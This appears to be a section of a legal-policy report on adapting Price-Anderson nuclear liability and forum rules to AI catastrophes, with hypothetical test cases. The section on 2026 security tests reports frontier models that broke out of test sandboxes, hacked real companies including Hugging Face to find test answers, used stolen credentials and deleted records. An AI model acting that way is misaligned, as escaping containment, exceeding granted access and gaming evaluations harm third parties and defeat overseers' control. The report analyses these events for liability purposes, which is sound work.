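In *Matthews v. Centrus Energy* (2021), the Sixth Circuit held that the Act broadly displaces separate state claims over a nuclear incident. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Eighth Circuit held in *Banks v. Cotter* (2022) that federal jurisdiction covers all nuclear incidents, even if the defendant had no license or indemnity agreement.

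After an ENO finding, claimants no longer have to prove fault, so the dispute over the standard of care matters much less. The finding therefore helps claimants most in the regions that follow *O'Conner*.

### Whether an AI declaration should decide the forum

The Three Mile Island suits are a strong argument against making federal jurisdiction depend on a declaration. Under the illustrative timetable, the AI board could take 150 days to decide whether an event qualifies. If jurisdiction depended on that decision, claimants would spend those months in dozens of courts, and judges might issue conflicting orders about the same logs. If the board then decided that the event did not qualify, the cases would remain scattered among those courts.

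An AI law with no threshold for harm would bring far too many cases into federal court, including every lawsuit over a chatbot's bad advice. *Price-Anderson Act Reauthorization* (Guttman 2002), a review by a lawyer who had represented nuclear weapons workers, describes a class action over Swatch watches that leaked tritium, the radioactive gas that made them glow. A federal court treated the leaks as a nuclear incident, so the Act applied.

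The board's notice is a better trigger than its decision for moving the claims into one federal court. The notice would come within a week, and the draft's minimum for petitions would keep out minor complaints. The cases would then stay in that court whatever the board decided.

Keeping the claims together matters most after a refusal or a missed deadline, when claimants may have to prove the total harm themselves and different juries could disagree about it. A single court could hold one hearing on the total and let every claimant take part.

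The residents' constitutional objection would come up again. The draft has a good answer for claimants who invoke the waivers, since each of them raises the federal question of whether the event met the federal definition. The objection is harder to answer for a claimant who relies only on state law. Scirica's reasoning would probably cover that person too, but other courts might not accept it.

### An event with no location

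The nuclear rule depends on a reactor having a fixed location. If a faulty AI model killed patients in 60 hospitals in 30 states, "where the incident takes place" would not identify any one place.

Congress faced a smaller version of this problem after September 11, 2001, when hijacked planes crashed in New York, Virginia and Pennsylvania. A law signed eleven days later created a single federal claim for damages from the crashes and gave the federal court in Manhattan exclusive jurisdiction over it. The law of the state where each plane crashed still governed the claims, unless it conflicted with federal law.

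The arrangement worked partly because few families sued. The same law set up a compensation fund for those who gave up most of their rights to sue, and about 97 percent of the families of the dead chose it. But the Manhattan court also received claims from more than 10,000 rescue and cleanup workers who said they had become ill at the site, and most settled in 2010.

| Which court | Precedent | Main advantage | Main drawback |
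|---|---|---|---|
| Where the harm happened | Price-Anderson Act | Close to victims and witnesses | Fails if the harm is spread out |
| The developer's home district | Ordinary lawsuits | Close to the developer's staff and records | Many jurors may have ties to the company |
| One court named by Congress | September 11 law | No argument over location | Congress has to guess in advance or act afterward |
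| A court chosen by a panel of judges | Multidistrict litigation | Can suit the particular event | Takes several weeks |

A court named in advance would become expert in AI cases, but developers and claimants' lawyers would both care a great deal about who became a judge there. The September 11 law avoided that problem because Congress already knew what had happened when it chose the court. An AI law can't count on Congress acting within eleven days of a catastrophe, so leaving the choice of court to a panel of judges is safer.

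### State or federal law for AI claims

Suppose a California company trains a model that runs in a Virginia data center and gives a hospital in Ohio the wrong dose for a patient from Kentucky. Under the nuclear formula, lawyers could argue for any of four states' laws. The statute should apply the law of the state where the person was harmed, here Ohio. That state is usually easy to identify, and a developer cannot change it by moving its servers.

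The draft waivers would make the most important rules the same in every state. State law would still govern who can sue over a death, how much a family can receive for grief, and similar matters. Claims over the deaths of two patients killed by the same error might therefore be worth very different amounts. Congress could write uniform federal rules on damages, but it would have to settle many questions that state courts have already answered.

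Congress should also avoid repeating the vague word "inconsistent", which has divided courts since the 1990s. If federal AI safety standards take effect, a developer will argue that following them proves it was careful. That argument could still matter after a declaration, because a claimant must prove gross negligence to recover more than the draft's liability cap. It would matter more to hospitals and other companies that remain under ordinary law. The statute could adopt the NRC's 1986 position and treat compliance as evidence of care that a court can weigh against other evidence.

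### Is multidistrict litigation enough?

Congress may not need a new rule to bring AI catastrophe claims into one federal court. Under a 1968 law, a panel of seven federal judges can send related lawsuits from around the country to one judge for the stages before trial. In the litigation over 3M's military earplugs, one court in Florida handled more than 200,000 claims and held 16 test trials before the company agreed in 2023 to pay about $6 billion.

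But the panel can move only cases that are already in federal court. If an Ohio family sues a California developer and a local hospital, the family and the hospital are citizens of the same state, so the developer usually cannot move the case to federal court. A California family can likewise keep a state-law claim against the developer in state court. The judge who receives the federal cases must send each one back for trial unless it ends earlier or the parties agree otherwise, as the Supreme Court held in *Lexecon v. Milberg Weiss* (1998).

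A 2002 law partly fills the first gap. It opens federal courts to suits over an accident that kills at least 75 people at one location, so it would not cover 110 deaths spread over 60 hospitals. At least one claimant and one defendant must come from different states, and the accident or the defendants must have some further connection to more than one state. A federal court used the law for claims from a 2003 nightclub fire in Rhode Island that killed 100 people.

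The forum rule is also one of the main examples Dobbins uses to argue against special procedures for one industry. Class actions and multidistrict litigation both existed in 1988, yet Congress wrote a separate system for nuclear claims. The Three Mile Island history somewhat supports the worry that such rules can favor an industry. After 1988 the defendants fought to keep the cases in federal court while the residents tried to get them out, and the Act lets only defendants and the government force a case to move.

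Dobbins also doubts that the rule is constitutional, though appeals courts have upheld it. Dobbins calls the expansion of federal jurisdiction "little more than a naked power grab" because state courts could hear these claims perfectly well.

One argument for using a single federal court is that ordinary procedure doesn't solve the problems of dividing a limited fund among a disaster's victims, reserving some of it for people who are not yet ill, and preventing contradictory findings about the same event. The Third Circuit accepted similar reasons in 1991, when it noted that Congress wanted victims treated alike and money kept for late claims.

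Congress could answer much of the objection by amending the general 2002 law, which applies only when the deaths happen in one place. Without that requirement, it would cover deaths caused by a contaminated drug or a defective car part as well as by an AI model. It would also need a threshold for financial losses, because a blackout or a theft might kill nobody. Part of an AI law's forum rule would then be an ordinary rule for large disasters and would not favor one industry. Until Congress makes these changes, an AI law needs its own provision.

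### An illustrative forum rule

These clauses continue the illustrative AI rule, and no legislature or organization has proposed them:

1. After the board publishes a notice about a possible AI event, any claimant, any defendant or the board can ask the federal multidistrict panel to send all related lawsuits, including those in state courts, to one federal district court. The panel decides within 30 days.
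2. The panel considers where the victims and witnesses are and which court has the capacity. It can choose the developer's home district only if much of the harm happened there or most claimants agree.
3. The court keeps the cases whether or not the board declares an event. After a refusal, it can return them if only a few remain.
4. If claimants argue that an undeclared event met the definition, the court holds one hearing on that question for all of them.
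5. The law of the state where a person suffered harm governs anything that the AI rule does not cover. Compliance with federal safety standards is evidence of care but does not prove it.
6. Claimants can have their own injuries and losses tried in the federal court nearest their home.
7. If claims may exceed the liability cap, total payments above 15 percent of the cap need the court's approval, and the court reserves money for harm that has not yet appeared.
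8. The same court hears claims for precautions that a public authority advised, even if the feared harm never happened.

The last clause avoids a gap in the nuclear rule. In 1988 Congress extended the Act to cover evacuations that officials reasonably order because of an imminent radiation danger, even if no nuclear incident occurs. But the clause that assigns cases to a court mentions only nuclear incidents, so it is unclear whether a suit over a precautionary evacuation has a designated court.

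## Four events run through the draft rule

This section applies the illustrative rule to four events, one that happened in 2026 and three invented, to test how its definition, timetable, waivers and forum clause work together. For each event, the board applies both versions of the definition. The two-part version requires large harm and a listed kind of failure by a frontier model, and the damage-only version requires large harm that a model substantially caused.

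### Models that entered real companies during security tests

Developers measure how well their models can hack by giving them practice targets, but in 2026 several models attacked real systems. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test, according to OpenAI (2026). They also used exposed login details for four accounts on other services.

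Most of the other cases happened in tests built by Irregular, a security company that works for several developers. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it on. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases, which Anthropic found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In the most damaging, a model took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 outside computers. Anthropic later reported a fourth case, from January, and said the model that reached the database had also deleted records.

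Meta said in August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May and said this did no damage, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

The incidents don't meet either version of the definition because the harm is far too small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models the company hosts. None of the companies gave a total cost. If the incidents had cost ten companies $5 million each, the total would be $50 million, half the amount required for a petition and a twentieth of the $1 billion threshold.

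Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, but the cost of doing so wouldn't count because the draft counts precautions only if a public authority advised them.

The two-part version would have raised a harder question if the losses had been larger. OpenAI's models clearly exceeded their limits, because they broke out of a closed environment. Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where its models could search, so the company could argue that its models exceeded none. The board could instead use the trigger for conduct that would be a crime if a person did it, but hacking laws generally require intent, and a person who believed the target was part of an exercise might not be guilty.

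Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. If the board had learned of it then, its notice would have been due on July 23. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose model had attacked it, but OpenAI came forward on July 21. Day 90 would have been October 14, and by then the board could have read OpenAI's 37-page technical report and a 91-page analysis by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Fortune reported the publication of both on August 26.

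Anthropic's explanation changed within that time. In July it said its models had believed the targets were part of a simulation, and that the cases were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that the targets were real, and it called their conduct reckless. A board that ruled in the first weeks would have relied on the earlier account.

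Under the 72-hour reporting rule, the board would have heard about Google's cases by early August, before Google confirmed them publicly on September 18. Irregular told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July.

The January case exposes a weakness in the draft, which makes a company save its records only once it learns that its model may be involved. Anthropic didn't find the case until August, and could do so only because it still had the transcripts. Records of security tests don't contain the public's conversations, so the privacy argument for deleting ordinary logs quickly barely applies to them, and the law could require developers to keep them for several years.

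No waiver matters here, because there is no declaration. In a case with far larger losses, a developer would blame Irregular's configuration mistake, and the draft would remove that defense. The developer might also say the victim had neglected its own security. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one of the sites as lacking several common protections. The draft would reduce the victim's award only if the victim was grossly careless.

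Irregular also said that the disclosures involving its tests were "not materially separate incidents". The draft adds together harm from the same flaw, but it doesn't require the flaw to be in a model or specify how several developers should share liability. Read literally, it could make Google pay for damage done by Anthropic's model. The draft should make each developer liable only for harm that its own model caused.

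The companies would still have to prove everything that ordinary law requires, including carelessness and the amount of their losses. The developers' own reports would help them do so. Anthropic wrote that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Federal evidence rules generally stop a claimant from using later repairs to prove carelessness, but courts often admit the investigation.

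Without a notice from the board, each lawsuit would stay in the court where the claimant filed it. So far Hugging Face seems more interested in cooperation. Its chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### An AI agent that shuts down thousands of firms

The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage gives a sense of what a large software failure costs. Microsoft estimated that a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, an insurer that specializes in technology outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of that. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated worldwide insured losses at $400 million to $1.5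 billion.

Now suppose that a company manages computer systems for 6,000 other firms and lets an AI agent, built on a frontier model, change their settings without asking anyone. One night the agent installs a wrong setting on 2 million computers, which stop working for two days on average. Nobody is hurt, but businesses lose $5 billion:

- $3.2 billion in income that the 6,000 firms lost while their own systems were down
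- $300 million to repair computers and restore data
- $1.5 billion lost by suppliers and customers whose own systems kept working

The event does not meet the two-part version of the definition. The agent had permission to change the settings, committed no crime, gave no help with a weapon and was not stolen. The event would qualify only if the board had already listed this kind of failure in a regulation. The board would have had good reason to do so, since the 2024 outage showed what one bad change can do even without AI.

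Under the damage-only version, the answer depends on the meaning of "lost use of property". The firms would say that it includes the income they lost while their computers were down. With repairs, that makes $3.5 billion, well above the threshold. The developer would say that the lost use of a computer is worth what it costs to rent another one. At $20 a day, renting 2 million computers for two days would cost $80 million, and repairs would bring the total to only $380 million. A drafter should settle this by stating that lost use includes income the owner lost because its own property stopped working. The rest of this example assumes that the law does so and that the board declares an event.

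The board could know a lot within a week. In 2024 CrowdStrike identified the faulty update within hours, and Parametrix published its estimate five days after the outage. CrowdStrike's detailed account of the cause followed in less than three weeks. In a case involving an AI agent, investigators would also have to find out what instructions it had and whether anyone had limited them. Ninety days should be enough if the management company kept its logs.

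**Which waiver matters?** One of the 6,000 firms, a trucking company in Tennessee, lost $900,000. Its contract limits claims against the management company to $30,000. A jury might find it 20 percent at fault because it had never tested its backups. It also waited a day before dispatching trucks by telephone, which cost it an avoidable $60,000.

| Loss | Without a declaration | With a declaration |
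|---|---|---|
| $700,000 of income, while its own systems were down | $30,000 from the management company | $640,000 |
| $120,000 to restore data | Up to $96,000 from the developer, if it was careless | $120,000 |
| $80,000 of orders, because customers were offline | Nothing | Nothing |
| Total | $30,000 to $126,000 | $760,000 |

Most of the difference comes from the clause that lets claimants recover financial losses. Without it, the economic loss rule would still have blocked the claim for lost income, though claimants would not have had to prove fault. Even the $96,000 depends on a court treating lost data as damaged property, which not every court does.

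The company might get around the limit in its contract by proving gross negligence. Delta Air Lines, which put its losses in the 2024 outage at $500 million, is trying that against CrowdStrike, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of its case proceed.

After a declaration, the trucking company still has to prove how much it lost. If it appears on the board's list of affected firms, the court presumes that the agent's change caused its outage. The federal panel would pick one court for all 6,000 firms, probably outside the developer's home district, since little of the harm happened there.

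The developer would then owe up to $3.5 billion for a mistake that its customer made possible. It could seek a share from the management company, but if a court found that company 80 percent responsible, the company would owe $2.8 billion, far more than most such companies could pay. This is the best argument for the two-part version in this case. Businesses can also insure against outages, and it is hard to explain why a firm shut down by an AI agent should recover more than one shut down by a careless engineer. The insurance argument weakens if insurers keep excluding AI losses, because the trucking company might then be uninsured.

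### An attack in which the model's help is disputed

A criminal kills 300 people with a kind of weapon on the draft's list. Three weeks later, police find that the attacker had spent months asking a frontier model for help. The developer had promised in its published safety plan that the model would refuse such requests, but the model answered some of them. The developer says the attacker already knew enough to succeed.

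**Is the definition met?** The event meets the two-part version however that dispute is resolved. It killed more than 100 people, and during it a frontier model gave help that it was supposed to withhold. The draft doesn't require the help to have made a difference.

Under the damage-only version, the board does have to consider whether the model's help made the difference, because the model must be a substantial cause of the harm. Suppose the attacker had a 20 percent chance of success with the model's help. The families' expert thinks the chance without it was 5 percent, so the help accounts for 15 of the 20 points, a 75 percent probability that it made the difference. The developer's expert thinks the chance without help was 15 percent, which makes that probability only 25 percent. The board could reasonably believe either expert.

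The board learns of the case when the police do, three weeks after the attack. A week later it knows the death toll and that the conversations took place. By day 90, engineers could put the same requests to the saved version of the model and compare its answers with what the attacker did. That would show what the model provided, but not what the attacker could have done without it.

The evidence could be much worse if the attacker had run a published model on a private computer. The developer would have no logs, and prosecutors preparing a trial might refuse to share what was on the machine. The board might reach day 150 without an answer. Under the draft, a missed deadline leaves the families free to prove in court that the event qualified, while an explained refusal creates a presumption against them. A board that could not decide would therefore harm the families less by missing the deadline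 than by issuing a refusal. The law should let it publish a finding of "undetermined", with the same effect as a missed deadline.

One of the dead was a nurse whose husband claims $2 million, mostly for her lost earnings. Without a declaration, he has to prove that the developer was careless, that the attacker's crime doesn't relieve the developer of responsibility, and that the attack probably would have failed without the model's help. The developer will contest all three. If he has an even chance on each, and the three are independent, his chance of winning is one in eight, and the claim's expected value is about $250,000 before he pays any experts.

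With a declaration under the two-part version, the nurse doesn't have to prove carelessness, and the developer cannot blame the attacker. The second waiver matters most because the attacker's crime would otherwise be the developer's main defense. Any terms of service the nurse had accepted would not matter either.

Under the draft rule, the husband would collect the full $2 million even if the model's help had been useless, because the developer is liable for all the harm that "the event" caused. That liability is too broad. A better clause would let the developer escape liability by proving that its model did not materially contribute. If the husband thought the developer had a 30 percent chance of proving that, the claim would be worth $1.4 million to him.

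The burden of proof matters when the experts disagree this much, because whoever has it loses if the court finds both sides' experts equally convincing. A declaration would shift the burden from the husband to the developer. The developer tested the model and wrote the safety plan, so it is in a better position to produce the evidence.

**What is left to prove?** The husband must prove that the nurse died in the attack and how much he lost. If all 300 families had similar losses, the total would be $600 million, far below the draft's $20 billion cap, so nobody would need to prove gross negligence to be paid in full. The forum clause adds less here than in the outage, because the 2002 law on accidents that kill at least 75 people in one place might already bring many of these cases into federal court. The clause's main benefit is a single hearing if the board makes no finding.

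### Injuries that build up over eighteen months

A developer updates a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people. Over the next eighteen months, doctors link 1,080 serious injuries to its advice, a steady 60 a month. Many of the injured took the wrong dose of a medicine. No single day or place stands out, and the first cases look like ordinary mistakes.

**Is the definition met?** The number that counts falls with each clause.

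| Clause | Serious injuries that still count |
|---|---|
| None | 1,080 |
| Only harm within twelve months | 720 |
| Only harm from the same flaw, here three-quarters of the cases | 540 |
| Only people who had not relied on output they requested, here a tenth | 54 |

The threshold is 500, so the event would qualify if users counted. Without them, 54 people remain, mostly children and elderly relatives to whom a user gave the medicine. The event does not qualify under either version, even though the chatbot met the first part of the two-part test by breaking its developer's rule against recommending doses.

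The process starts when somebody notices the pattern. Suppose a state attorney general petitions the board in month 15. The petition needs evidence of 50 serious injuries, a tenth of the threshold. Among people who count toward the threshold, the flaw has caused 4.5 serious injuries a month, or 54 in the previous twelve months, so the board opens a proceeding.

After 7 days it has a large number of medical reports but no date or place to put in its notice. By day 90 it could match many of the reports with saved conversations and test whether the update changed the answers. Some evidence may be gone, because the developer had no duty to keep old versions of the model before it learned of the problem. Nobody would know how many injured people had never told a doctor about the chatbot.

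None of the waivers applies without a declaration. Users who accepted an arbitration clause would probably have to arbitrate, and the developer could then argue that they should have checked the advice. Injured children and relatives who never agreed to any terms could sue in court.

The board's notice would still let the federal panel gather all the related lawsuits, including those of users a declaration could never help. That would at least save each claimant from having to investigate the same update.

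Each person would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective or the developer careless, and that the advice caused the injury. That is possible. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her teenage son's suicide. But here, hundreds of users would each have to prove the same flaw.

The exclusion for users looks harder to justify in this case than it did in the abstract. One reason for it was to keep a popular chatbot's unrelated mistakes from adding up to a catastrophe, and the same-flaw clause already does that. The remaining reasons are that adults can often check advice before acting on it, and that strict liability might lead developers to make their chatbots refuse most medical questions, including useful ones. As a compromise, the rule could count users once the board finds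 that a single flaw injured them, while still letting the developer argue that a particular user ignored a clear warning. The 540 injuries would then meet the threshold.

### The results

The table applies the draft as written, except that it counts income lost while a firm's own systems were down.

| Event | Two-part version | Damage-only version | Waiver that matters most | Clause that decided it |
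|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security tests | Not declared | Not declared | None | The $1 billion loss threshold |
| Outage | Not declared | Declared | Recovery of purely financial losses | The list of model failures under the two-part version, and "lost use of property" under the damage-only version |
| Attack | Declared | Uncertain | No defense that a criminal intervened | Help that the safety plan required the model to withhold under the two-part version, and "substantial cause" under the damage-only version |
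| Chatbot injuries | Not declared | Not declared | None | The exclusion of people who relied on output they had requested |
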